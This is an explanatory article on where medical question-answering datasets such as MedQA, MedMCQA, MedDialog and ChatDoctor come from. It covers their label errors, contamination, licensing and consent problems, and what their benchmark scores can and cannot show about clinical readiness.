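# Web-Scraped and Expert-Curated Datasets for Medical Question Answering, and What Each Can Prove About Clinical AI

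## What medical question-answering datasets are and where their contents come from

A medical question-answering dataset is a set of medical questions with either reference answers, which the dataset treats as correct, or criteria for grading free-text replies. Developers use these datasets to build and compare language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which learn to generate text by training on very large amounts of it. Some datasets are web-scraped, with hundreds of thousands of items that a program copied from websites, usually without contacting the people who wrote them. Others are expert-curated, with a few hundred or a few thousand items that clinicians wrote, selected or checked under a stated procedure.

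Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who collected it, when, how and why, and what anyone has done to it since. In medicine that record is often incomplete. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a systematic review of 187 studies, found 48 that gave too little detail to establish where their test data came from.

The same medical problem can appear in datasets in very different forms. In an invented example, a 68-year-old woman takes two blood-pressure medicines, lisinopril and a diuretic (a drug that makes the body pass more water), and wants ibuprofen for a sore knee. The three drugs together can injure the kidneys.

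An exam question might describe a 68-year-old woman on lisinopril and a diuretic who began taking ibuprofen two weeks ago and whose creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has since doubled. It asks for the best next step and offers four choices, and the answer key is "stop the ibuprofen". On a patient forum, her son might write "mums on 2 bp tablets, one makes her pee loads, knee is agony, ibuprofen ok??" and a user whose account shows a doctor's title might reply that a few days with food should be fine. In a third form, the son sends his message to a chatbot, and the reply is graded with a physician-written rubric, a list of criteria with points. The chatbot earns points for asking what the tablets are and whether she has kidney disease, and for advising against ibuprofen until a pharmacist or doctor has checked. It loses points for stating that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure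 tablet. OpenAI's HealthBench uses this rubric format.

The exam question gives the candidate every necessary fact, including the laboratory result, whereas the son has no laboratory result and doesn't know which facts matter. A model earns points under the rubric for seeking the relevant facts, though the points reflect one physician's opinion of what matters most.

### Three uses of a dataset

The first use of these datasets is to train models. Pre-training is the initial, general stage and uses a corpus (a large collection of text) that may exceed a trillion words. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller dataset that developers choose for a task. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), most medical models start as general models and receive medical training later, because starting from scratch costs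 far more.

Nobody knows which false claims a corpus contains until someone examines it. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched three open corpora for pages on twelve disputed medical claims and used a language model to sort a sample of the pages by the side they took. In one corpus, Dolma, 61% of the pages that took a side on whether fluoride causes cancer supported the claim. For the claim that vaccines cause autism, the share was 31%, or an estimated 46,000 documents. Most supporting pages came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

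Jia and colleagues then tested models on the claims. When asked whether any evidence existed for a false claim, four general-purpose models backed it in 10% of replies. When the question assumed the claim was true ("How do vaccines contain microchips?"), they backed it in 31%. Models with extra medical training still backed the claims in 17% and 27% of replies. The experiment was small, with twelve claims and a handful of older models, and it doesn't measure how today's assistants behave. Its most useful finding is that the share of pages supporting a claim tracked the models' errors better than the raw number of such pages did, which suggests that a false claim does the most harm where few pages rebut it.

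A dataset can also supply reference material for a model to use when it answers. In retrieval, a search program finds passages in a chosen collection and gives them to the model along with the question, so that the answer can draw on a guideline or a journal article. If the collection's provenance is poor, the model may be given bad sources. A search that matches on wording can return an old abstract about a drug beside a current one that contradicts it. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) presents a test of this problem built from the Australian medicines regulator's material and abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. A citation doesn't guarantee that an answer is well supported. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, point out that retrieval does not by itself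 make the passages relevant or the answer faithful to them. Of the 157 health-care studies in their review, only 47 evaluated the search step separately.

How much the choice of collection matters is open to dispute. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models (which anyone can download) on ten biomedical question sets. Retrieval typically changed accuracy by only a point or two, and expert and lay sources worked about equally well in most settings. The researchers suspect that the models make poor use of the retrieved passages. If so, the result gives little reassurance that source quality is unimportant, because a model that gains little from good passages may also be little affected by bad ones, and a better model might rely on both.

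The remaining use of these datasets is to test models. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, and developers compare models by their scores on it. Poor provenance in a benchmark can mislead people who rely on the scores, such as a hospital choosing a product, but it doesn't change the model itself.

### Where the contents come from

Wang and colleagues sorted the training data of medical models into 16 types of source. The table groups the main sources of both training and test data.

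| Origin | What it makes cheap | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Exam websites | Thousands of questions that a machine can score | Who checked the answer key; whether models have trained on the questions |
| Patient forums and consultation sites | Patients' own wording, with replies, in bulk | Whether the advice was right; what happened to the patient |
| General web crawls | Text on every topic, at enormous scale | Who wrote most pages, and how many of their claims are false |
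| Journal abstracts and articles | Dated findings with named authors | Whether a finding still stands and applies to a given patient |
| Hospital records | The language and disorder of real care, for those with access | What staff left out or got wrong; whether another hospital would look the same |
| Questions and rubrics written by clinicians | Repeated grading of free-text answers, once the rubric exists | Whether other clinicians would agree; whether patients ask such questions |

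Web text and hospital text differ more than one might expect, given that both are about medicine. Jia and colleagues found the shorthand "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) 10,766 times in the hospital discharge notes they examined, but estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a training corpus drawn mostly from the web, used it in that sense. All but one of the models they tested misinterpreted the abbreviation.

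Language models are a newer source of text for these datasets, and opinions of that text differ. Lei and Yin (2025), in *Technological Evolution and Research Trends of Intelligent Question-Answering Systems in Healthcare*, credit it with low cost and high quality. Wang and colleagues say that people usually have to check and correct it. Their caution seems right for medicine, because such text doesn't record a real patient or clinical event and ultimately derives from whatever the model that wrote it was trained on.

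### Four properties that people run together

A dataset can be free to download, have a known source, be correct, or resemble clinical work, and it can have any of these properties without the others.

When a dataset is public, outsiders can check results based on it, but its test questions can also end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can inflate the model's score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: a crawler picks up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions, fine-tuning sets include near-copies, and some developers add test items on purpose. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that copies spread quickly through repositories and forums, which limits how much restricting access can help.

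Leaked test questions can greatly inflate a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment that let four base models, which have had only pre-training, keep writing after they had answered a test question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 85% of one science test this way. When leaked items earned no credit, its average over 20 general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last.

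Medical benchmarks show milder signs that models have seen the questions before. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models only the answer choices for 2,576 questions from three public benchmarks and asked them to reconstruct each question. The strongest models reconstructed about one in four. Models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest, so familiarity probably helps but doesn't explain most of the score. However, a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive choices, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the question was new to it.

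An item has a traceable origin if a reader can follow it back to a named source and a date, so a hospital can withdraw an answer after a guideline changes. A traceable item can still be a poor one, even when it comes from a respected source. *RealMedQA* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) is a free dataset whose answers are recommendations from NICE, the body that publishes clinical guidelines in the UK. Medical students and a language model wrote questions to fit the recommendations, and four of the students then rated 1,200 of the pairs. Only 230, or 19%, combined a question that a doctor would plausibly ask with a recommendation that fully answered it. Those 230 pairs count as curated because the students checked them.

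Correctness concerns the reference answers. A label error is a reference answer that is wrong or that the information in the question does not support. The ibuprofen exam item would have one if its key were "double the lisinopril". Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 questions that all twelve models missed, out of 3,076 on four benchmarks. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. A newer model then classified 65 of the 107 keys as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician judged them, and models with overlapping training data can share a mistake, so the number of errors is unknown. Dropping the doubtful questions left the ranking of the models unchanged. But less than a point separates the top models overall, and a few bad keys could account for that gap. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high to be told apart.

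Free-text answers have no key, so people must judge them, and people differ. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent graders reach the same judgement. Researchers usually correct it for luck with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80% of answers and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

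In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, with three physicians on each answer. For whole answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 on correctness but only 0.24 on whether the answer communicated the risks. The low agreement on risks is troubling because clinicians are supposed to catch missing warnings. In Kell and colleagues' project, the students agreed well on whether a human-written question was plausible (0.85, on a completely-or-not scale) but poorly on whether the guideline answered it (0.37). Of the 94 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review that used human graders, only 26 reported agreement. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are correct, because graders with the same training may miss the same errors.

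Even when experts get everything else about a dataset right, they can miss its resemblance to clinical use, the property most easily missed. Kell and colleagues criticize BioASQ, an expert-written set of biomedical questions, for this. Many of its questions concern basic science, and it was not designed for clinical use. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found a weakness of this kind in nearly every paper.

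It is unclear whether exam performance reflects clinical ability. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, found that 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models tested them on exam-based benchmarks. They then matched each question in MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, to ten hospital cases that depended on the same drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the cases, while Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which makes the comparison less reliable, and both models are now old. A simpler experiment on current models also suggests that exam scores can overstate clinical ability. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices, so that the models saw only the question, as they would if the son in the invented case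 asked it. With nothing else changed, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

### What evidence for deployment would have to show

There is little evidence for deployment, meaning results that bear on whether a system is safe and useful with its intended users and patients. Bedi and colleagues' review of 519 studies, summarised in *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, found that 5% used real patient care data and 4.6% looked at readiness for deployment. In Zhao and colleagues' 2026 review, 89% of studies tested their system only offline, outside any working clinic.

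Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, compared 39 medical benchmarks and reported scores of 84–90% on tests of knowledge and 45–69% on tests that imitate practice. They call exam scores insufficient and misleading guides to clinical readiness. It is believable that scores are lower on the practice tests, but the size of the gap is less so because the two groups of tests use different scoring rules, and earning 60% of the points on a rubric is not the same as answering 60% of questions correctly.

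*A roadmap for medical large language models* asks for evidence closer to real tasks, real users and real care. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, which compared ways of answering patients after surgery, spells out much of what that would take. With the problems of grading added, the standard for judging any dataset result comes to this:

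- The questions came from the people who will use the system, in their own words, with the spelling mistakes and missing facts left in.
- Qualified graders followed a stated procedure, looked for harm and omissions as well as errors, and reported how often they agreed.
- People who used the system understood more, chose better care or had better health than similar people without it.
- The result held at more than one site and for different groups of patients, including those who read poorly.
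- The system fitted the work of the clinic, so that staff did not lose the time it saved by correcting its drafts.

No dataset can meet the third requirement alone, since it contains no patients whose health could change. A good one can still rule out a system without the expense of a clinical trial, for example if a chatbot assures the son that ibuprofen is safe with any blood-pressure tablet.

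## Exam questions collected from websites: MedQA and MedMCQA

MedQA and MedMCQA are large sets of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, and developers test medical language models on them more than on almost any other dataset. A program can mark the answers, and the scores look easy to interpret because doctors sit the same kind of exam. On MedQA, though, physicians have judged far more questions faulty than the number that now separates the leading models.

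### How the questions were gathered and checked

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which has 61,097 questions from exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The name now usually means the English part, which imitates the US Medical Licensing Examination. The researchers scraped this part from three exam-preparation websites (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio) and included both real and mock exam questions.

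Nearly all the English questions describe a patient. In one, a 67-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day since he was 20 feels well apart from a mild cough and frequent urination, and the candidate must pick the test he needs now. The correct answer is an ultrasound of the abdomen, because US guidelines recommend one scan for a bulging aorta in men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked. Answers like this are correct only while the guideline remains in force. Jin and colleagues don't mention the guideline, and explain the answer by the man's age and the lack of information about his abdomen.

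Jin and colleagues removed duplicates, shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option from each question at random, citing fair-use law. That left four options, so a guess has a 25% chance of being right. Two doctors looked at 100 English questions and found enough evidence in the researchers' collected textbooks to answer 88 of them. The researchers report no check of the answer keys and no filter for questions that refer to a missing picture.

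*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a much larger set, built from the exams that Indian medical graduates sit to enter specialist training. Automatic cleaning rules dropped questions with images or tables, questions without exactly four options, and questions containing words such as "graph", "map" and "India". Excluding the word "India" presumably removed questions about Indian disease patterns and health programs, which a doctor in India needs to know. People supervised the spelling and grammar corrections, but Pal and colleagues list no cleaning step in which a clinician checked the answer key.

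| | MedQA (English part) | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Three exam-preparation websites | Official exam papers, plus websites and books of mock tests |
| Questions | 12,723 | 193,155 |
| Training / development / test | 10,178 / 1,272 / 1,273 | 182,822 / 4,183 / 6,150 |
| How the researchers divided them | At random | By exam, with mock tests for training only |
| Average length of a question | About 118 words | About 14 words |
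| Best score in the original paper | 36.7% | 47% |

Developers use the training questions to teach a model, the development questions to adjust it and the test questions to measure the result. But many researchers report MedMCQA scores on the 4,183 development questions, so two published scores may be based on different questions.

MedMCQA's questions are short and mostly test single facts. Many have little to do with general medicine. According to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), 1,203 of the 6,150 test questions, about a fifth, are on dentistry, while 372 are classed as medicine. A hospital that wants help on its medical wards would learn more from the scores by subject than from the overall score.

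### From 37% to a retired benchmark

In 2020, the best model on MedQA, BioBERT-Large, scored 36.7%, barely above the 36.1% scored by a keyword search that Jin and colleagues had tuned for medical terms. They gave no human score for comparison because candidates' results range from nearly full marks to failure. Pal and colleagues gave a human score of about 90% for MedMCQA, but that is the score of top candidates in the Indian exams.

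*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) reported that Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini models, scored 91.1% on MedQA. The latest scores on the *MedQA* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, date from April 2026. OpenAI's o1 came first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

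OpenAI's o1 tops the list, which is good evidence that the benchmark is saturated. The model came out in 2024, and no other model on the list beat it in the following year and a half, although models improved greatly at other work. Vals AI slightly overstates the saturation when it writes that almost all recent models score over 95%, since its own list has GPT 5.2 at 94.13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.06%.

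MedMCQA leaves more room for improvement than MedQA. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and found mean scores of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA. On MedXpertQA, a newer set of specialist questions with about ten options each, the mean was about 24%. Many of the 61 models are small, so these averages reflect the field as a whole and are a poor guide to how the best models perform.

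### What 18 physicians made of the questions

Saab and colleagues had physicians re-examine the whole MedQA test set because some questions referred to missing figures and some answer keys might be out of date. They recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States, and at least three judged each question.

Each physician first answered without seeing the answer key and could choose more than one option. The physician also noted whether anything was missing, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and whether it might change the answer. The physician then saw the key and could revise the answer. Saab and colleagues counted a label error if the revised answer still left out the key's option, and called a question ambiguous if the revised answer included more than one option.

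To combine the judgments, they drew a committee of three at random from each question's raters, repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the results. When they required a unanimous vote, 3.8% of questions lacked information, 2.9% had label errors and 0.7% were ambiguous, for a total of 7.4%.

A question on Vals AI's page shows how missing information can make an answer key unreliable. A 71-year-old woman has been tired for eight months, and her blood tests include an alkaline phosphatase of 100 units per liter. The candidate must choose the most useful further test, and the keyed answer is gamma-glutamyl transpeptidase, which helps show whether a raised alkaline phosphatase comes from the liver. But many laboratories count 100 as normal in an adult. If it is, ferritin, a measure of iron stores, is a reasonable choice, because low iron can cause tiredness even without anemia. Candidates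 in the real exam can open a table of normal values, but the question on the page comes without one.

The 7.4% figure depends heavily on the voting rule. With majority votes, Saab and colleagues discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. Even the unanimous rule didn't require all three of a question's raters to reject it, because the draw could pick the same physician more than once. If two of the three rejected it, a committee would vote unanimously to discard it in 8 of every 27 draws. The 7.4% is therefore an average over many committees and doesn't correspond to a fixed list of discarded questions.

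The reported agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Individual physicians matched the unanimous vote on label errors 87.6% of the time, but a physician who never reported an error would have matched it 97.1% of the time, because so few errors were confirmed unanimously. Agreement on the medicine was low. Any two physicians' answers overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the answer key and by about 75% afterward.

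It is unclear why the key had so much influence. Seeing it may have reminded the physicians of something they had forgotten, or they may have deferred to it, in which case the audit missed some wrong keys. The audit may also have marked some correct keys as wrong, because these were primary care physicians judging questions from many specialties, they spent a little over four minutes on each, and nobody told them to look anything up.

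### Counting the unfit questions

About 94 of the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set (7.4%) have problems: roughly 48 are missing information, 37 have label errors and 9 are ambiguous.

Among the top models, o1 leads GPT 5.1 by only 0.14 percentage points, or about two questions in 1,273. The top ten all score within 0.64 points of each other, or about eight questions. Chance alone could account for these gaps, since the margin of error for a score of 96.5% on a test of this length is about one point either way.

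These conversions are approximate because Vals AI used 2,000 questions drawn at random from MedQA instead of the standard test set. Its scores must also be averages over more than one pass, since a single pass over 2,000 questions can only produce multiples of 0.05%. If the larger sample has the same share of unfit questions, it contains about 148 of them, and the result of the comparison doesn't change.

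A score of 96.5% also means that a model must agree with many of the doubtful keys:

1,273 × 0.965 ≈ 1,228 answers that match the key, which leaves 45 that don't

94 unfit questions − 45 = 49

Even if all 45 misses were on unfit questions, the model would still have matched the answer key on 49 of the 94 unfit questions (52%), whereas random guessing would match about 24.

That is the minimum, and Med-Gemini's results suggest the true figure is higher. When Saab and colleagues excluded the unfit questions, its accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8%. These figures correspond to about 113 misses on the full set and about 97 on the remaining questions. Only about 16 misses were therefore on the excluded questions, so Med-Gemini matched the answer key on roughly four in five of them.

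### Why models match doubtful keys

Some of the faults may be harmless. A question that refers to a missing X-ray can still describe what it showed, and the key to an ambiguous question is at least one of the acceptable answers. A model that matched the key on every question of these two kinds, disagreed with it on the 37 questions where it is wrong, and made no other mistakes would score 97.1%. The best models get about eight fewer questions right, so their scores could in principle come from sound medical knowledge alone.

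Two studies give this view some support. Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models often converged on an answer that differed from the key. Warner and colleagues, who used language models to grade free-text answers, noticed that some newer models could correct poor reference answers.

But it doesn't fit Med-Gemini. Med-Gemini missed only 16 of all the unfit questions, so it must have matched at least 21 of the 37 answer keys that the physicians rejected. Either the physicians were wrong about many of those keys, or the model had some other way of finding them.

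A model can sometimes find the correct answer from clues in the options. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) hid the questions and showed models only the answer options. Some large models chose the correct answer more than half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The correct answer might stand out because it is worded more carefully than the others, or because the options together reveal the topic. Such clues would work equally well on a question with a missing figure.

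Models may also have learned the answer keys during training. The questions were already free to read online when Jin and colleagues collected them, and Vals AI warns that developers may have used the published dataset in pre-training. A model that has never seen the test questions can still learn a website's patterns, including its mistakes, from other questions on the site. Google fine-tuned Med-Gemini on MedQA's training questions, which came from the same websites as the test questions because the split was random.

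Med-Gemini also searched the web when its answer was uncertain, and repeated rounds of searching raised its score from 87.2% to 91.1%. These searches could return a journal article that answers the question, but also the page from which researchers scraped the question.

Pal and colleagues took more care to keep training and test material apart. They noticed that exams repeat similar questions, so they divided the data by exam. They also removed a question from the development and test sets if its text was more than 90% similar to another question's, measured by the number of characters one would have to change. But this rule misses reworded questions. For example, "Drug of choice for absence seizures" and "Which medicine is preferred in petit mal epilepsy?" (both invented here) ask for the same fact in different words.

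There is little direct evidence of contamination on these exams. The best available is still Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test, which can't fully separate memorization from good guessing. Outsiders can't search the training data of the leading commercial models. Developers could help by publishing which questions their models miss, which would show how often the models match answer keys that specialists agree are wrong. A model that matches many of these keys has probably learned them from its training data.

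### Answers that change with the options

If a model knows the answer to a question, it should give the same answer when the options are relabeled or moved. Cocchieri and colleagues tested this with about 3,150 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam benchmark. Besides the original, they made six other versions of each question:

- The correct option always comes last.
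- The options have no letters.
- The options have Roman numerals.
- The model must pick the three wrong options.
- "None of the provided options" replaces the correct option.
- There are no options, and the model must answer in its own words.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered about 90% of questions correctly in the ordinary format, but only about 60% correctly in all seven versions. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash answered about 50% correctly in all seven. The three smaller models that Cocchieri and colleagues feature, all medical adaptations of general models, each scored below 30% on this measure.

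The drop is real but easy to overstate. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each version would get all seven right only 48% of the time, and GPT-5-mini was more consistent than that. It also scored above 80% on six versions and just over 60% on the other, so a single version accounts for much of the drop.

The versions aren't equally fair, either. Many exam questions ask for the "best" next step or the "most likely" diagnosis. If the best step is removed from the list, the second best becomes the best available, and a sensible doctor might choose it over "none of the provided options". A model that does the same loses a point, but its answer doesn't show that it misunderstood the medicine.

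Grading the free-text version needed two other language models, which added some error. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the hardest cases, in which an answer matched none of the options, and found that the grading model had judged 81% of them fully correctly.

Shuffling the options is a fairer test because it doesn't change the medical content. Warner and colleagues found that order mattered most for small models but also affected some leading ones. On M-ARC, a set of 100 questions written to catch habitual reasoning, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when they shuffled the options and by 2 points when they repeated the test in the same order. GPT-5.1's score varied by 5 and 3 points respectively, so most of its variation was ordinary randomness between runs.

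They also compared two versions of a set of Medbullets questions, one with four options and one with a fifth, wrong option. Scores were often lower on the five-option version, sometimes by a lot, and small models' scores fell most. Jin and colleagues deleted a wrong option from every MedQA question, so models would probably score lower on the questions as they appeared on the websites.

Vals AI kept the answer options the same and added racial stereotypes to the description of the patient in each question, such as a remark that the patient seemed distrustful of doctors. The additions were meant to leave the right answer unchanged. Both o1 and Llama 3.1 70B did significantly worse than on the original questions for every racial group tested. A significant difference can be small, and Vals AI calls for more testing before concluding that the models are biased. Still, o1 had the highest score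 on the exam, and it did worse when the questions included irrelevant remarks about the patient, which are common in real medical notes.

### What the exams are still good for

Defenders of these benchmarks have a reasonable case. Experts write real licensing questions, and Pal and colleagues say that people with medical training also wrote every question and option in MedMCQA's mock exams. The 7.4% figure also means that more than nine in ten MedQA questions drew no unanimous objection from the physicians. Even Cocchieri and colleagues, who criticize multiple-choice tests, call them a practical screening tool and a necessary but not sufficient basis for assessing medical knowledge.

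The tests are also cheap to run. Warner and colleagues estimate that running an open model on their whole set of automatically scored benchmarks cost between about $2 and $940 in computing time. By comparison, three physicians each spending 255 seconds on each of 1,273 questions would need a combined 270 hours or so to check the questions just once.

The exams can still identify weak models. On Vals AI's list, GPT 3.5 scored 58% and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 63%, both more than 30 points below the leaders. The 94 unfit questions can't explain a gap that size. The scores are useful to a clinic that wants to run a small model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, since small models vary the most.

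A very low score, however, may result from answers in the wrong format. Cohere's Command R+ scored 2.65%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and Vals AI notes that the model struggled to give its answers in the required form. Warner and colleagues wrote a more lenient grading program because even GPT-5.1 sometimes replied with a paragraph when asked for a short answer.

A clinic could therefore reasonably reject a model that scores 60% on MedQA, after checking that its answers were read correctly. But the clinic has no good reason to prefer a model that scores 96.5% to one that scores 96%, and neither score measures how the model would handle a patient who leaves out half the facts.

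## Patient questions and doctors' replies taken from online forums

Patients who write to doctors online leave out facts, misspell their medicines and ask about whatever frightens them, which may not be what matters most. Exam questions lack these features, so researchers have copied hundreds of thousands of patients' questions and doctors' replies from consultation websites and forums to train and test medical models. The questions are real, but the replies are much less dependable, and many projects still treat them as correct answers.

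### From a consultation website to ChatDoctor

*MedDialog* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2020) contains 257,454 English consultations from 2008 to 2020, taken from HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, two websites where patients write to doctors. Each consultation consists of one message from the patient and one from the doctor. A larger Chinese part, from the website Haodf, has more back-and-forth.

Three years later, another team used the same two websites for *ChatDoctor* (2023), an early chat model with medical training. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a general model from Meta, on about 100,000 HealthCareMagic consultations. A program removed very short conversations, most of which contained nothing useful, and a grammar checker corrected the rest. These corrections changed patients' own wording, which is the main reason to use such data. The team also removed faulty replies by hand, but they don't explain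 who judged the replies or what counted as a fault.

The team then erased anything that identified a patient or a doctor. This protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone from checking whether a doctor was licensed, in which country or in what specialty. MedDialog's raw files, by contrast, include the web address of each consultation, which lets researchers check the original page but also makes it available to anyone trying to identify the patient.

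To test ChatDoctor, the team collected about 10,000 more consultations from iCliniq and treated the doctors' replies as "ground truth". They compared each model's answers with those replies using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning. ChatDoctor beat ChatGPT by less than 0.01 on a scale that runs up to about 1. Even a large lead would have proved little about safety, because a model that repeats a doctor's mistake scores better than one that corrects it.

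### Consent and licenses

He and colleagues don't mention asking patients for consent. The ChatDoctor team declared that their study involved no human participants. Researchers who use text that is already online often take this position, but it is odd here because the dataset was made from the symptoms of some 100,000 people.

HealthCareMagic and iCliniq had both banned copying in their terms before ChatDoctor's release in March 2023. The *Dataset Card for MedDialog*, which describes the data on the sharing platform Hugging Face, reproduces these terms. HealthCareMagic's, last updated in August 2012, prohibit "scraping" for any purpose. iCliniq's, updated in April 2022, have a similar ban that expressly covers patients' queries. Breaking a website's terms isn't automatically illegal, and countries differ on what researchers may copy. But the card assigns the copyright to the websites, and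 it is hard to see how someone who copied the text could license it to others.

Hugging Face's *medical_dialog* page lists MedDialog's license as "unknown", and a 2024 copy of the site's page for *ChatDoctor-HealthCareMagic-100k*, a repost of ChatDoctor's training data, shows no license. However, the *ChatDoctor-10k* page lists an MIT license, and Hugging Face also hosts a mixture of ChatDoctor's data and two Chinese datasets under an Apache 2.0 license. Both licenses allow almost any use, including commercial use, so a startup that checked only the label would think it had permission to use the data.

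The card gives no information about consent. Its sections on personal and sensitive information and on who wrote the text still contain the template's placeholder, "More Information Needed".

### What happened to the copies

The reposted training set had 112,000 rows and about 8,750 downloads, according to an August 2026 copy of the Hugging Face page for *chatdoctor-mistral-lora*. This is one of the tools derived from the set, a small add-on that adapts a model from the company Mistral.

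Me-LLaMA, a more serious project, also used the data. Its fine-tuning set included consultations from both HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, according to PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data. Anyone can download the forum consultations, but PhysioNet restricts Me-LLaMA to credentialed users, presumably because the model was also trained on hospital notes.

The ChatDoctor team reserved iCliniq for testing, according to its instructions, which are preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms. Me-LLaMA was trained on iCliniq questions, so any score it received on them would be contaminated. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), however, lists iCliniq among ChatDoctor's training data.

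The "processed" English version of MedDialog on Hugging Face almost certainly contains the wrong data. A developer would expect a quarter of a million consultations on all of medicine, but the dataset's card lists only 603 examples (482 training, 60 validation and 61 test), and the sample it shows is a question about COVID-19. *On the Generation of Medical Dialogues for COVID-19* (2020), from an overlapping group of researchers, describes a separate dataset with exactly 603 English consultations about COVID-19 and similar illnesses.

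### What Reddit's verification establishes

Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues (2023) built MedRedQA from r/AskDocs, a section of Reddit where people describe their symptoms and volunteers reply. Moderators verify clinicians, label their replies, and ban pseudoscience, payment for answers and text written by AI. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe MedRedQA as 51,000 pairs of questions and physician answers, posted between July 2013 and April 2022. The last posts came seven months before ChatGPT's release, which also makes AI-written answers less likely.

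The physician label in MedRedQA is better evidence of who wrote a reply than anything left in ChatDoctor's data. It shows that moderators accepted the writer's credentials, but a dermatologist may know little about chest pain, and a second doctor may never have read the reply. MedRedQA keeps only the physician reply with the most votes. Any Reddit user can vote, and readers without medical training may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one.

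Many of the pairs are also incomplete. Sambara and colleagues removed questions that mentioned images, questions that the patient had edited (since the doctor might have answered an earlier version) and messages of fewer than ten words. This left 33,090 pairs, so more than a third of an already cleaned dataset was unsuitable for their purpose.

### One consultation, step by step

A consultation reproduced by He and colleagues shows how the faults arise. A 39-year-old woman has had mild pain in the left side of her chest for four days. Six months earlier her ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, was normal, but her hemoglobin and vitamin B12 were low. She can't see a doctor in person because of a lockdown.

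The doctor can't examine the patient either, but suggests acid reflux, muscle pain or nerve pain, and recommends a muscle relaxant and vitamin B12. The doctor then advises her to lose weight, although the record doesn't mention her weight, and to do at least 30 to 40 minutes of cardio a day, before requesting an ECG near the end of the reply. Daily exercise is questionable advice for someone with unexplained chest pain who hasn't yet had the ECG.

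The doctor also asks whether she has heartburn. Her answer would change the advice, but the conversation in the dataset ends with the doctor's message. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to ask a question and prescribe in the same message, without waiting for the answer. *MidMed* (2023), which is based on the Chinese part of MedDialog, dealt with short exchanges by keeping only conversations of more than four messages, because the shorter ones were usually poor. The same rule would remove every consultation in the English part, which suggests how little follow-up the English data contain. The rule would be too strict there, however, since one long email can contain more information than five lines of chat.

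Some of the advice depends on the country. The doctor refers to the muscle relaxant by a brand name, and the drug, thiocolchicoside, isn't approved in the United States. Because the doctor's country has been removed, a model can't learn where the advice applies.

Advice also goes out of date. In the COVID-19 sample on MedDialog's dataset card, a patient with a sore throat asks for something to boost immunity. The doctor replies that COVID-19 tends to cause a cough, whereas strep throat usually doesn't. The reply ends with its date, March 21, 2020. Sore throat later became one of the most common symptoms of COVID-19, so a model that learned this contrast without the date would have a misleading rule.

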